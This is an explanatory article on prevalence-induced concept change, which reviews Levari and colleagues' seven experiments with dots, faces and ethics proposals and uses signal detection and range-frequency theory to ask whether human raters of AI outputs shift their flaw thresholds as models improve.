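# Prevalence-induced concept change and the shifting threshold for flaws in human ratings of AI outputs

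## What is prevalence-induced concept change, and what has it to do with rating AI outputs?

Prevalence-induced concept change is the tendency of people to widen a category when its instances become rare and to narrow it when they become common. Psychologists have shown it in the laboratory with coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals. It may also affect the people who rate what AI systems write.

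Suppose a rater marks flaws in a chatbot's answers. In her first months she marks invented court cases, wrong sums and recipes that would make people ill, but ignores stiff phrases and needless caveats. A year later, after the company has replaced the model twice, she sees serious errors only once or twice a day. She now marks the stiff phrases and needless caveats too, and the number of flaws she records per hundred answers has barely changed.

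Her manager, who sees only the tally, may conclude that the model has stopped improving. But perhaps the model has improved a good deal and her threshold has moved down behind it. The tally fits both stories. (The rater is invented, and the evidence that real raters of AI outputs behave like this is much thinner than the evidence about dots.)

### Prevalence, concept and threshold

Prevalence is the share of items in a series that belong to the category a person is looking for. If 20 answers in 100 contain a factual error, the prevalence of factual errors is 20%. The person's concept is the range of things she would count as members of the category, and her threshold is the point where that range begins. For AI outputs, the flaw threshold is the severity at which a rater starts to call something a flaw.

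A strict rater therefore has a *low* flaw threshold. Some researchers use the opposite scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write of an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before a voter accepts it. As voters become stricter, the acceptance threshold rises and the flaw threshold falls.

The term comes from *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), which reports seven experiments that changed how common the targets were and tested whether people's concept of a target changed in response. The term applies only when the change in prevalence causes the change in concept. A rater who becomes stricter because her employer has issued new guidelines, or because she is tired of the chatbot's manner, has moved her threshold, but not because flaws became rarer.

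A moving threshold is not always a mistake. Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the experiments, gave two examples in Neuroscience News' *The Problem with Solving Problems*. A doctor in an emergency room full of gunshot victims tells a man with a broken arm to wait, but on a quiet Sunday she should see him at once. A radiologist, however, should not start to find tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare. Whether a moving threshold is a problem in ratings of AI outputs depends on what the ratings are for. A product team that wants to know what irritates users today may accept a moving standard, but anyone comparing this year's model with last year's needs a fixed one.

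### Telling a moved threshold from a sharper eye

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such yes-or-no judgements, sorts them into four kinds. A rater's judgement is a hit if she flags a flawed answer and a miss if she passes it. It is a false alarm if she flags a sound answer and a correct rejection if she passes it.

From these counts come two measures. Sensitivity, written d', describes how well she tells flawed answers from sound ones. The criterion, written c, describes how much evidence she requires before she says "flaw": a liberal criterion requires little, a conservative one much. To compute them one takes the hit rate H (the share of flawed answers she flags) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of sound answers she flags), and converts each into a z-score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. Then

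d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, use a toy example about acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and their figures also work for flaws. Suppose experts have already judged 25 of 50 answers flawed and the other 25 sound. A rater then flags 20 of the flawed answers and 10 of the sound ones. Her hit rate (H) is 0.8 and her false-alarm rate (F) is 0.4. The corresponding z-scores are 0.842 and −0.253, which give a sensitivity (d') of 1.095 and a criterion (c) of −0.294. The negative c means that she leans towards answering "flaw".

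In an earlier session on the same 50 answers, she flagged 15 of the flawed answers and 5 of the sound ones. H was 0.6 and F was 0.2, which gives the same d' of 1.095 and a c of +0.294. Her flags rose from 20 to 30 between the sessions because she came to require less before objecting, while her ability to tell good answers from bad stayed the same.

The hit rate alone would have been misleading here, because a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 looks like better sensitivity. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of decades of vigilance research. Psychologists saw detection rates fall over a long watch and attributed this to failing attention, though a more conservative criterion would have produced the same fall. False alarms help distinguish the two explanations, because a more conservative criterion reduces them too. Skinner and Giesbrecht also point out that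 when false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so a shift towards caution becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity.

All of this requires an answer key, which exists for a wrong sum but not for a preachy tone. The psychologists had the same problem with their dots. Levari and colleagues held that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so they did not compute d' or c. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) did compute them in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, but only after splitting the colour range in the middle and defining one half as blue.

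### How to read a response curve

Researchers can still draw a response curve without an answer key. The horizontal axis shows the stimulus scale, here the severity of a defect from 1 to 10, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of items at each level that people say yes to.

Suppose the rater at first flags 10% of defects at severity 3, 50% at severity 5 and 90% at severity 7. A year later she flags 10% at severity 1, 50% at severity 3 and 90% at severity 5. The curve of her flagging rate against severity has the same shape but has shifted two points to the left, so her threshold, taken as the 50% point, has dropped from 5 to 3. A shift to the right would have meant that she flagged fewer defects at the same severity.

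The two curves differ most in the middle of the scale. In both years, the rater flags an invented court case and passes a faultless answer, so the curves stay close together at the ends. Levari and colleagues found this pattern when blue dots became rare, with the early and late curves separating over the ambiguous colours.

A steep curve for one person means that she cleanly separates what she flags from what she passes. The average curve for many people can be shallow even when each of them does this, because their thresholds differ. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading the slope of the average as a measure of individual sensitivity.

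A computer can specify the colour of a dot exactly, but people have to judge how severe a defect in an AI output is, as they did with the faces and research proposals in the 2018 experiments. If the people who supply the severity scale drift along with the raters, the two curves will coincide and hide the shift, so the scale has to be fixed before the comparison starts.

### What AI developers do with human ratings

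The rater in the opening case marks errors one by one. Translation researchers routinely use the same method on machine translations, under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Raters mark something only if they judge it bad enough, so the marks depend directly on their threshold for flaws.

Others score whole answers against a rubric, a written list of grades. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a language model's outputs on a five-level rubric that included "degraded" and "already correct". They agreed only moderately (a kappa of around 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A rubric defines the threshold in words, but raters still have to decide where one grade ends and the next begins.

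In a third method, raters choose the better of two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, read the replies of two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Choosing the better reply requires no threshold, because visitors compare the replies with each other, but voting "both are bad" requires a threshold for what counts as bad.

Developers also use such choices to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. The reward model can then score any new answer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A rater's habits therefore affect the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model.

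Developers commonly treat these judgements as ground truth. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) criticises this practice and argues that they should first check whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise the related concern that labels may reflect the rater's state, such as stress, as well as the quality of the answers. They present this as a possibility to audit for, not a finding.

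Labelling operations often guard against errors by giving the same item to several people, taking the majority verdict and mixing in "gold-standard" items with known answers, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). A majority vote works well against careless mistakes, which differ from person to person, but much less well against a shift in threshold that all the raters share. Raters who see the same stream of ever better answers might well shift together.

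### Three reasons for more flags

When the number of flags rises, the outputs may have become worse, the raters may have become better at spotting flaws, or their threshold for calling something a flaw may have dropped. The example with 50 answers can be extended to illustrate all three.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | All flags | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 20 | 1.095 | +0.294 |
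| Worse outputs | 21 of 35 | 3 of 15 | 24 | 1.095 | +0.294 |
| Sharper detection | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 25 | 1.683 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 30 | 1.095 | −0.294 |

If the outputs have become worse, the rater judges as before but has more flaws to find. If her detection has sharpened, she catches flaws she used to miss and flags sound answers no more often than before. (Her c also changes, even though she requires as much evidence as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between flawed and sound answers, and that midpoint has shifted.) If her threshold has dropped, she flags more of both the flawed and the sound answers. A manager without an answer key sees only the total number of flags, which rises in all three cases.

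Raters may also mark more errors because they have become better at finding them, which would be welcome. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters review translations that they or someone else has already marked. They change and delete some marks, but a main benefit seems to be that they find errors the first pass missed. The error count can therefore rise even when the translation hasn't changed.

People's thresholds differ greatly even before any drift begins. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetoric in research papers on language technology, four people checked the same 151 items for straw men, positions an author sets up only to knock down. One coder found 7 and another found 42. The kappa between these two was only 0.18, but given their totals, that means six of the first coder's seven items were also among the second's 42. They seem to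 have agreed about the worst cases and disagreed about how mild a case could be and still count. If a company replaced a rater like the first with one like the second, its flaw count would rise sixfold even though neither the model nor either rater's threshold had changed.

Chen and colleagues build the same three causes into their analysis of Chatbot Arena. In their model, a voter rejects both answers when she perceives even the better one as falling below her acceptance threshold. Rejections therefore rise if her threshold rises, if she reads more closely and so perceives lower quality, or if something outside her, such as harder requests, makes the answers worse. They then looked at fourteen pairs of unchanged models that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes in these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. This was part of a wider rise that measured changes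 in the requests, the website and how the models were served did not explain, which suggests that the voters changed. But Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from the votes whether thresholds rose or voters read more closely. The data also do not show that the rise happened because bad answers became rarer.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, often become less willing to report one and so miss more of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues treat it as the main hazard in labelling rare events, because the misses carry over to models trained on the labels. Lyu and colleagues produced both effects with the same dots. When blue dots became rare, people who were told after each judgement whether they were right called fewer dots blue, while people who got no such feedback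 called more of them blue. So a rater who now rarely sees gross errors might start to flag trivial flaws, or she might start to overlook the gross errors that remain, which would make the model look better than it is.

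## What did the original seven experiments find?

People's concept of a target expanded in the six experiments where targets became rarer and shrank in the one where they became more common. Levari and colleagues tested 342 Harvard students in total, of whom 210 judged coloured dots, 48 judged faces and 84 judged research proposals.

The experiments follow the same plan. Students judge a long series of items one at a time, answering yes or no. For the stable group, the share of targets stays the same throughout. For the other group, the experimenters change it after an opening stretch. Both groups have the same amount of time to get bored or improve with practice, so if only the other group starts to judge similar items differently, boredom and practice can't be the reason.

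### Study 1: a thousand dots

The experimenters recruited 22 students for Study 1 but excluded one who had a minor medical problem during the session. The remaining 21 each judged 1,000 dots on a computer screen. Each dot appeared on a grey background for half a second, followed by a question mark that stayed until the student pressed a key labelled "blue" or "not blue". The experimenters told the students beforehand that some stretches might contain many blue dots and others only a few. The students received no feedback on their judgements, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

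The colours ran in 100 small steps from very purple to very blue. The experimenters split this range in the middle and defined prevalence as the share of dots from the blue half. Prevalence stayed at 50% in the stable group. In the decreasing group it was 50% for the first 200 dots, 40% for the next 50, 28% for the next 50, 16% for the next 50 and 6% for the remaining 650. Over the last 200 dots, a student in the decreasing group saw about 12 from the blue half, compared with about 100 for a student in the stable group.

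Levari and colleagues drew two response curves for each group, one from the first 200 judgements and one from the last 200. In the stable group the two curves nearly coincide, so judging 1,000 dots in one sitting did not by itself move anyone's threshold much. In the decreasing group the curves differ. Students called dots of the same colour "blue" more often at the end than at the beginning, including some they had earlier called "not blue".

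The late curve in the decreasing group is based on far less data for the blue half of the colours than for the purple half. The group had only ten or eleven students, and each judged about 12 dots from the blue half. That gives some 120 judgements for 50 colours, or two or three per colour, compared with about forty per colour in the purple half. The main claim, that students began to call purple dots blue, concerns the better-sampled purple half.

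The curves would have been the same whether the purple dots came to *look* bluer or students merely became readier to press "blue", so the key presses can't show which happened. Levari and colleagues nevertheless write that participants began to "see" purple dots as blue.

### What the reported numbers measure

Levari and colleagues reported the shift as a coefficient from a form of logistic regression, not as a distance along the colour scale or a difference in percentage points. The regression predicts the log-odds of a "blue" answer. If p is the share of "blue" answers, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. The model allowed each student to start with a different threshold and drift at a different rate. Each group with a changed mix has its own coefficient, which compares it with the stable group. The coefficient is for the product of three variables: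 the student's group, the dot's colour and how far the session had got.

| Study | Students analysed | Judgements each | What changed | Coefficient against the stable group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 | Same fall, announced beforehand | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| 3 | 91 | 800 | Same fall, no instruction | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
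| | | | Same fall, instruction to be consistent | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
| | | | Same fall, instruction and prize | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
| 4 | 37 | 800 | Same fall, in steps | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| | | | Same fall, all at once | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| 6 | 48 | 800 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
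| 7 | 84 | 240 | Unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to about 4% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so in every experiment the answers changed over the session differently than they did in the stable group. These numbers are model coefficients, so 21.98 does not mean that students called 22% more dots blue. Converting them to percentages requires the model's other coefficients, which Levari and colleagues do not list.

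The coefficient is also an indirect measure of a moved threshold. The rater of AI outputs in the response-curve example at first flagged 10% of defects at severity 3 and 50% at severity 5, and a year later flagged 50% and 90%. In log-odds, she rose by the same amount at both severities, from −2.2 to 0 at severity 3 and from 0 to 2.2 at severity 5. In a model like this one, this equal rise would appear in the product of group and time, and the coefficient on the triple product would be zero, even though her threshold had dropped by two points.

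The triple product measures changes in the steepness of the curve, so a purely sideways shift would not affect it. The evidence that the threshold moved comes from the graphs, where the early and late curves visibly separate. Levari and colleagues add that other methods, including an analysis of variance on the answers grouped by trial, gave the same basic pattern. It would be unwise to rank the experiments by their coefficients, and those for faces and proposals are also on different scales from the one for colour.

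### Studies 2 and 3: warnings, instructions and money

Study 2 tested whether the result of Study 1 arose only because students had not noticed that blue dots were becoming rarer. The experimenters told the decreasing group in advance that blue dots would "become less common" and told the stable group that the number would stay the same. The 39 students whose data they analysed behaved like those in Study 1. The stable group's curves coincided, and the decreasing group's curves separated in the middle of the colour range.

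Everyone in the decreasing group of Study 2 received the warning. The effect still occurred, but without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning weakened it. Comparing the coefficient with that of Study 1 would not help much, because the two studies used different students and small samples.

Study 3 tested measures closer to those an employer would try with a rater whose standards drift. It had 91 students in one stable group and three decreasing groups. The first decreasing group got no special instruction. The second was told to be consistent: once they had judged a dot, they should do their best to "respond the same way if you see it again". The third got the same instruction and the chance to earn a $10 bonus, which went to each of the five most consistent participants.

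In all three decreasing groups, the late curve separated from the early one. The coefficient was 21.98 without an instruction, 27.84 with the instruction alone, and 15.34 with the instruction and the prize. When Levari and colleagues compared the groups directly, the paid group's coefficient was 6.64 lower than that of the group without an instruction, with an interval from 3.56 to 9.94. By this measure, payment reduced the effect but did not remove it. The coefficient fell by about 30%, but this does not mean that students called 30% fewer purple dots blue.

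The summary that people changed their concept "even when they were instructed and paid to resist it" is correct but omits that the effect was smaller in the paid group. This omission affects how people explain the effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss an explanation from range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item by its place among the items they have seen. They count it as a strength of this account that the adjustment is automatic and therefore unaffected by incentives. The supplement to the 2018 experiments doesn't quite support this, because the paid group's coefficient was clearly lower than the other groups'.

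The figure for the instruction alone is odder, because it was 5.86 higher than the figure for no instruction (interval 1.91 to 9.78). This could mean that asking people to be consistent made matters worse, but the coefficient also responds to changes in steepness, and students who are trying hard to be consistent may well draw a sharper line between blue and not blue, wherever they put it. Levari and colleagues offer no explanation, and a single comparison between small groups is weak evidence for telling managers to stop asking for consistency.

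The prize was also modest. If the four groups were about equal in size and the paid students competed only with each other, about 23 people competed for five bonuses, for an average of about $2 each. They received no reports on how consistent they had been, so they had to keep their standard steady from memory over hundreds of dots, each shown for half a second. A larger reward, or a reward combined with information about one's own drift, might do more, but Study 3 tested neither.

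The experimenters never told students that people tend to widen their idea of blue when blue becomes rare, or asked them to watch for this in themselves. In Study 2 they announced that blue dots would become rarer, and in Study 3 they asked for the same answer to the same dot. The abstract's phrase that participants "were forewarned about it" could give the impression that students were told about the effect. The experiments therefore don't show whether a rater of AI outputs could correct for a drift whose direction she knows.

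### Studies 4 and 5: sudden falls and rising prevalence

In the first three studies, blue dots became rare in steps over 150 trials. Study 4 tested whether people can hold a standard when prevalence changes abruptly and lose it only when the change is too gradual to notice. The 37 students were in three groups. In the stable group, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. In the second group, that share fell in the usual steps, and in the third it dropped straight from 50% to 6% after trial 200.

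Both falls produced the effect, with nearly identical coefficients of 15.92 and 15.26 (a difference of 0.66, with an interval from −3.96 to 5.34). With only a dozen or so students in each group, the experimenters could have missed a difference of up to a third of the effect. The result therefore shows that a sudden drop does not prevent the effect, but not that the speed of the change is irrelevant. The sudden drop is probably the closer parallel for AI raters, whose employer may replace a model overnight, though this is an inference from an experiment with dots.

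Study 5 reversed the procedure by making blue dots more common over time. For the 11 or so students in the increasing group, 6% of the first 200 dots came from the blue half. The share then rose through 16%, 28% and 40% to 50%, where it stayed from trial 351 to trial 1,000. The stable group again saw 50% throughout. The effect also reversed, and students in the increasing group were less likely at the end than at the beginning to call a dot from the middle of the range blue (the coefficient was −8.13).

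In Study 5, the mix changed and people said "blue" less freely, which rules out the explanation that any change in the mix unsettles people and makes them say it more freely. If raters of AI outputs behave in the same way, the effect would hide decline as well as improvement. After a faulty update that made serious errors common, raters would become more lenient about mild errors and so understate how much worse the model had become.

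### Study 6: threatening faces

The dots differed only in colour, and few people care whether a dot is blue. In Study 6, 48 students judged whether the person in a picture was a threat. The pictures came from a set of computer-generated faces that people in earlier research had rated for how threatening they looked. The experimenters took faces from the two extremes and used software to morph one into the other in small steps, producing a series of 60 faces.

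Each student saw 800 faces, again for half a second each. In the decreasing group, the share of faces from the threatening half of the series fell from 50% to 6%, in the same steps as the share of blue dots in Study 1. Students in this group were more likely to call a given face a threat at the end than at the start, while the stable group's judgments did not shift.

The scale is less objective than the one for dots because it rests on people's judgement. Levari and colleagues acknowledge this and say they call it "objective" for consistency. The scale came from earlier ratings and a fixed order of blends, so it could not shift with the students' judgements during the experiment.

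### Study 7: research proposals

Study 7 is the closest of the seven to rating AI outputs, because the students read short texts and decided whether each was acceptable. They acted as reviewers on an ethics board and pressed "approve" or "reject" for proposed experiments on human volunteers. Levari and colleagues are referring to these proposals when they write in their abstract that participants came to see "innocuous requests as unethical".

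Before the experiment, Levari and colleagues needed a scale of severity, so they wrote 381 proposals of at most 37 words each and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rater read 76 proposals for $1 and answered, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"), whether researchers should be allowed to conduct each proposed experiment. The experimenters dropped the answers of five raters after hidden check questions showed that they had not been reading.

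They then sorted the proposals by average rating into ethical (above 6), ambiguous (above 4 and up to 6) and unethical (4 or below). In one ethical proposal, participants list the cities they would most like to visit. In an unethical one, participants lick a frozen piece of human faeces and then receive mouthwash. In an ambiguous one, participants are "given a plant and told that it is a natural remedy for itching", but the plant actually causes itching, and the researchers record how they react.

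All the raters saw the same 15 proposals at the end, which let the experimenters measure their agreement. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.85. The experimenters then kept the proposals in each category on which the raters had differed least, which left 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals. The students in Study 7 therefore saw unusually uncontroversial proposals. Flaws in AI outputs are not preselected in this way, and the people who rate them often disagree more.

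Each of the 84 students judged 240 proposals with no time limit. In the stable group, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout. In the decreasing group, it was 33.3% for the first 96 proposals, 25% for the next 24, 16.6% for the next 24, 8.3% for the next 24 and about 4% for the last 72. Students in the decreasing group therefore saw about three unethical proposals among the last 72, compared with 24 in the stable group.

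Levari and colleagues compared the first 48 decisions with the last 48. The stable group was as likely to reject an ambiguous proposal at the end as at the beginning, while the decreasing group had become more likely to reject one. The change was concentrated in the ambiguous proposals, so the abstract's description of them as "innocuous" is a little strong. For example, a study that gives people an itch by deceiving them is not innocuous, though the original raters leaned towards allowing such proposals, giving them average ratings between 4 and 6.

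Each student probably read each proposal only once, because the totals work out exactly that way: 80 of each kind for the stable group, and 47 unethical proposals, all 80 ambiguous ones and all 113 ethical ones for the decreasing group. If so, students did not reverse their verdicts on particular proposals, but late in the session they rejected proposals about as dubious as others they had accepted early on. Drift would have to appear the same way in most rating of AI outputs, where new answers keep arriving and raters seldom see an old one again.

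### How large was the effect?

Each student made hundreds of judgements, which makes it easier to detect a shift than to judge how much it matters. Levari and colleagues report no percentage-point differences, but the data needed to calculate them are public in *Data and Materials for "Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment"* (2018).

In a pilot experiment, Lyu and colleagues ran a version of the dot task online without feedback and found a shift with a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the average shift divided by how much it varies between people, and 0.6 is conventionally considered medium. From this they calculated that they would need 31 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift at a strict level of significance. That figure does not transfer directly to Study 1, because each of their participants completed several conditions, but it suggests that the ten or eleven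 students in Study 1's decreasing group were a small sample. The evidence for the effect in dots comes more from its reappearance in Studies 2, 3 and 4 than from Study 1 alone.

The shift may be smaller for texts. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) reused the design of Study 7 with descriptions of people's behaviour and symptoms. They found a shift in the same direction and called the effect small.

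The size of the shift matters because a threshold can move and still hide little of the drop in blue dots. Suppose a student calls every dot beyond the middle of the colour range blue, and all colours within each half are equally common. At 50% prevalence, she answers "blue" to half the dots. At 6%, she would answer "blue" to 6% of them if her threshold stayed where it was. To keep answering "blue" to half the dots, she would have to move her threshold from colour 50 to about colour 27, nearly halfway into the purple half.

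Levari and colleagues argue that a widening concept can mask the decline of a problem. The direction of the shift in students' judgments supports this, but the researchers give no figure for how much of the decline it masked. The AI rater's tally in the opening example would stay almost flat only if her threshold shifted far enough to cancel almost the whole improvement, and the seven experiments do not establish a shift that large.

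### Limits of the evidence

The procedures have some strengths. Levari and colleagues set a minimum sample size for each study, kept recruiting until the end of the academic term and did not look at the results until they had finished, so they could not stop when the results looked good. They report every exclusion (eight students across the seven studies) and say that none affected whether a result was significant. However, most of the groups were small. The open-science group FORRT lists *Prevalence-induced concept change* among its nominations for replication. Its page describes the phenomenon as robust and includes a request for new data, ideally from laboratories.

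All the participants who made the yes-or-no judgements were Harvard students, with average ages between 18 and 23, and many took part for course credit. The effect could be weaker in professional raters, whose training and written guidelines might keep their thresholds stable. It could also be stronger, because they work for months and their thresholds have far more time to shift than in a single laboratory session. The seven studies don't show whether the shift would keep growing, level off or disappear overnight, because none of them tested the students again the next day.

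The stimuli also varied along a single scale. The dots and faces were designed that way, and the proposals were placed on one by averaging ratings. An AI answer can be false, rude, too long or unsafe, and a rater may become stricter about tone without becoming stricter about facts. Study 7 is the closest to this situation because its proposals could be objectionable for different reasons, such as deceit, disgust or pain. But Levari and colleagues analysed only the overall rating of each proposal, so it is unclear whether students became stricter about all of these or only some.

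Finally, the students may not have made a mistake at all. Levari and colleagues write that the concept change "occurred when it should not have", but they also say that there is no correct answer to whether a dot is blue. Nobody in Study 1 had asked the students to keep their concept fixed, so a student who took "blue" to mean "blue for this lot of dots" had not misunderstood anything.

Study 3 gives stronger evidence that the students were making an error. The experimenters asked some students to give the same answer to the same dot, which made each student's earlier answers the standard, and those students still departed from it. An employer can test raters of AI outputs for drift in a similar way. Even without an answer key, she can check whether raters judge the same output as they did before, provided they knew they were supposed to be consistent.

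## Why does the threshold move?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations but have not settled on one. The best known is that people judge each item by its place among the items they have seen. Another is that the last few items sway the next judgement, and a third is that people notice how rarely they are saying yes and become more willing to say it. All of these would move the threshold in the observed direction, but they imply different durations for the shift and different ways to prevent it.

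As blue dots became rarer, the students in the 2018 experiments, who never learned whether they were right, called ambiguous dots "blue" more often. This needs explaining because a student who only wanted to guess right would have said "blue" less often. Suppose a dot is so close to the middle of the colour range that she can't tell which half it comes from. When half the dots come from the blue half, either guess is equally likely to be right. When only 6% do, "not blue" will be right about 94 times in 100.

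### Judging an item by its place among the others

The psychologist Allen Parducci published range-frequency theory in 1965, long before anyone had named prevalence-induced concept change. According to the theory, a person's judgement of an item depends on two things. The first is its range value R, which is how far the item lies from the lowest towards the highest item she has seen, from 0 to 1. The second is its frequency value F, the share of the items she has seen that rank below it. (This F has nothing to do with the false-alarm rate.) The judgement J is a weighted average:

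J = wR + (1 − w)F.

The weight w ranges from 0, where only the rank matters, to 1, where only the extremes matter.

In an illustrative case, colours run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), w is 0.5, and a student says "blue" whenever J is above 0.5. At even prevalence, with the colours evenly spread, a dot at 45 has an R of 0.45. Its F is also 0.45, because 45% of the dots are less blue. J is therefore 0.45, so she says "not blue".

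When only 6% of the dots lie above 50, the extremes are the same, so R is still 0.45. But 94% of the dots are now in the lower half, and nine-tenths of those are less blue than 45, so F is 0.94 × 0.9 = 0.846. The dot's colour hasn't changed, but it is now bluer than most of the others, so J rises to 0.65 and she says "blue".

For a dot of colour x in the lower half, J is now 0.5 × (x/100) + 0.5 × (0.94x/50), or 0.0144x. J reaches 0.5 when x is about 35, so the boundary has fallen from 50 to about 35.

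| Dots the student sees | R of a dot at 45 | F | J | Her answer | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half above 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Not blue | 50 |
| 6% above 50 | 0.45 | 0.846 | 0.65 | Blue | 35 |
| 6% above 50, scale stretched to 200 | 0.225 | 0.846 | 0.54 | Blue | 42 |
| None above 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Blue | 25 |

With the boundary at 35, she calls about 35% of the dots blue. That share has fallen by 15 percentage points, while the true share of dots from the blue half has fallen by 44, so the shift hides about two-thirds of the decline. How much it hides depends on w. At w = 0.8, the boundary falls only to about 42 and she calls 20% of the dots blue. At w = 0, it falls to 27 and she keeps calling half of all dots blue, however rare dots from the blue half become.

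A repeat of the dot task suggests that w = 0.5 does not exaggerate the shift. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) report results for one colour, a third of the way from purple to blue. In the group for whom blue became rare, younger adults judged this dot "blue" 19% of the time in the first 200 trials and 73% of the time in the last 200. The boundary for a typical younger adult must therefore have dropped from above 33 to below it, which is at least as far as in the example. Devine and colleagues call the figure anecdotal because it concerns a single colour.

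Range-frequency theory also accounts for two other results from 2018. When blue dots become more common, the ambiguous dots lose rank and the boundary rises, as it did in Study 5. In Study 4, a sudden fall in blue dots shifted the boundary as much as a gradual one, which makes sense if rank depends on which dots a student has seen rather than how quickly the mix changed.

The formula does not specify which earlier dots a new dot is ranked against. By the end of Study 1, about 18% of all the dots a student had seen came from the blue half, because the early trials had so many. If she ranked a new dot against every dot since the start, the boundary in the example would be about 38. If she ranked it only against the last hundred or so, it would be 35. The difference is small here, but it would matter for someone who has been rating for a year. Albrecht and Spektor point out that it is unclear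 whether the shift permanently restructures the category or lasts only as long as the local mix of items.

If the theory applies to AI outputs at all, a rater will keep flagging exactly the same share of them as the model improves only if she stops seeing the worst flaws and forgets them, at least with w at 0.5. Suppose flaws are scored by severity, with 100 the worst. As long as she occasionally sees a very severe flaw, the top of her range stays at 100, which keeps her threshold somewhat higher. If those flaws stop appearing and she forgets them, the top of her range drops to 50 and her threshold falls to 25. She then flags exactly half of the outputs, as she did before the model improved.

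### Stretching the scale

If range matters, adding more extreme items should push the threshold back up. In the example, if the bluest dots go up to 200 instead of 100 and still only 6% of dots lie above 50, a dot at 45 keeps its rank but lies less than a quarter of the way up the range. Its J drops from 0.65 to 0.54, and the threshold rises from 35 to 42.

David Levari, who led the 2018 experiments, tested this idea in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). He made one category rarer while extending its range, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. According to Albrecht and Spektor, this reduced or eliminated the effect. The result counts against the explanation that students simply try to keep up their number of "blue" answers, because very blue dots are called "blue" wherever the boundary is, and making them bluer would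 not change the count.

The simple formula explains a reduced shift more easily than an eliminated one. With w at 0.5, the top of the scale would have to rise to about 833 to bring the boundary back to 50. With w at 0.8, a top of 128 would be enough, but rarity also moves the boundary much less at that weight. It is therefore hard to find a single value of w that produces a large shift and also lets a modest extension of the scale remove it, at least when colours are spread evenly within each half. Comparing the sizes of the two effects in the same people would test the theory more severely than showing that both go in the predicted direction.

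People bring standards with them, so the boundary may not start in the middle of the scale, where the example put it and where range and rank alone would place it. A 2022 experiment on body size used 61 computer-generated pictures of women, from emaciated to very overweight. The researchers expected pictures close to the middle one, with a body mass index (BMI) of 19.79, to be the most ambiguous, partly because of the range on display. They later told Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, that judgements had been most open to shifting at a BMI between about 23 and 32.

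The World Health Organization counts people as overweight from a body mass index of 25. The women in the experiment seem to have kept the idea of "overweight" they had before they saw the pictures. A trained rater of AI outputs likewise starts with guidelines and memories of other models, and J has no term for either.

### The influence of the last few items

In *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change* (2018), the psychologist Robert Wilson explained the same data without any ranking. In his model, the student has a fixed way of responding to each new dot, which depends partly on the dots and answers just before it. The probability p that she answers "blue" is

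p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = b₀ + b₁ × (current dot) + b₂ × (past dots) + b₃ × (past answers).

This is the same kind of logistic function as in the analysis of the 2018 experiments, so x is the log-odds of a "blue" answer. The constant b₀ is her general leaning towards "blue", and b₁ is how strongly the current dot's colour affects her answer. The other two terms, for past dots and past answers, have opposite effects. After several purple dots the next one seems bluer to her, but after several answers of "not blue" she tends to give the same answer again.

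Both sums give less weight to older trials. When Devine and colleagues fitted the model to their own participants, the fading rate for past answers averaged 0.45 per trial in younger adults. If the latest answer counts as 1, the one before it counts as 0.45, the next as 0.20, then 0.09 and 0.04. An answer from six or seven dots ago has almost no influence.

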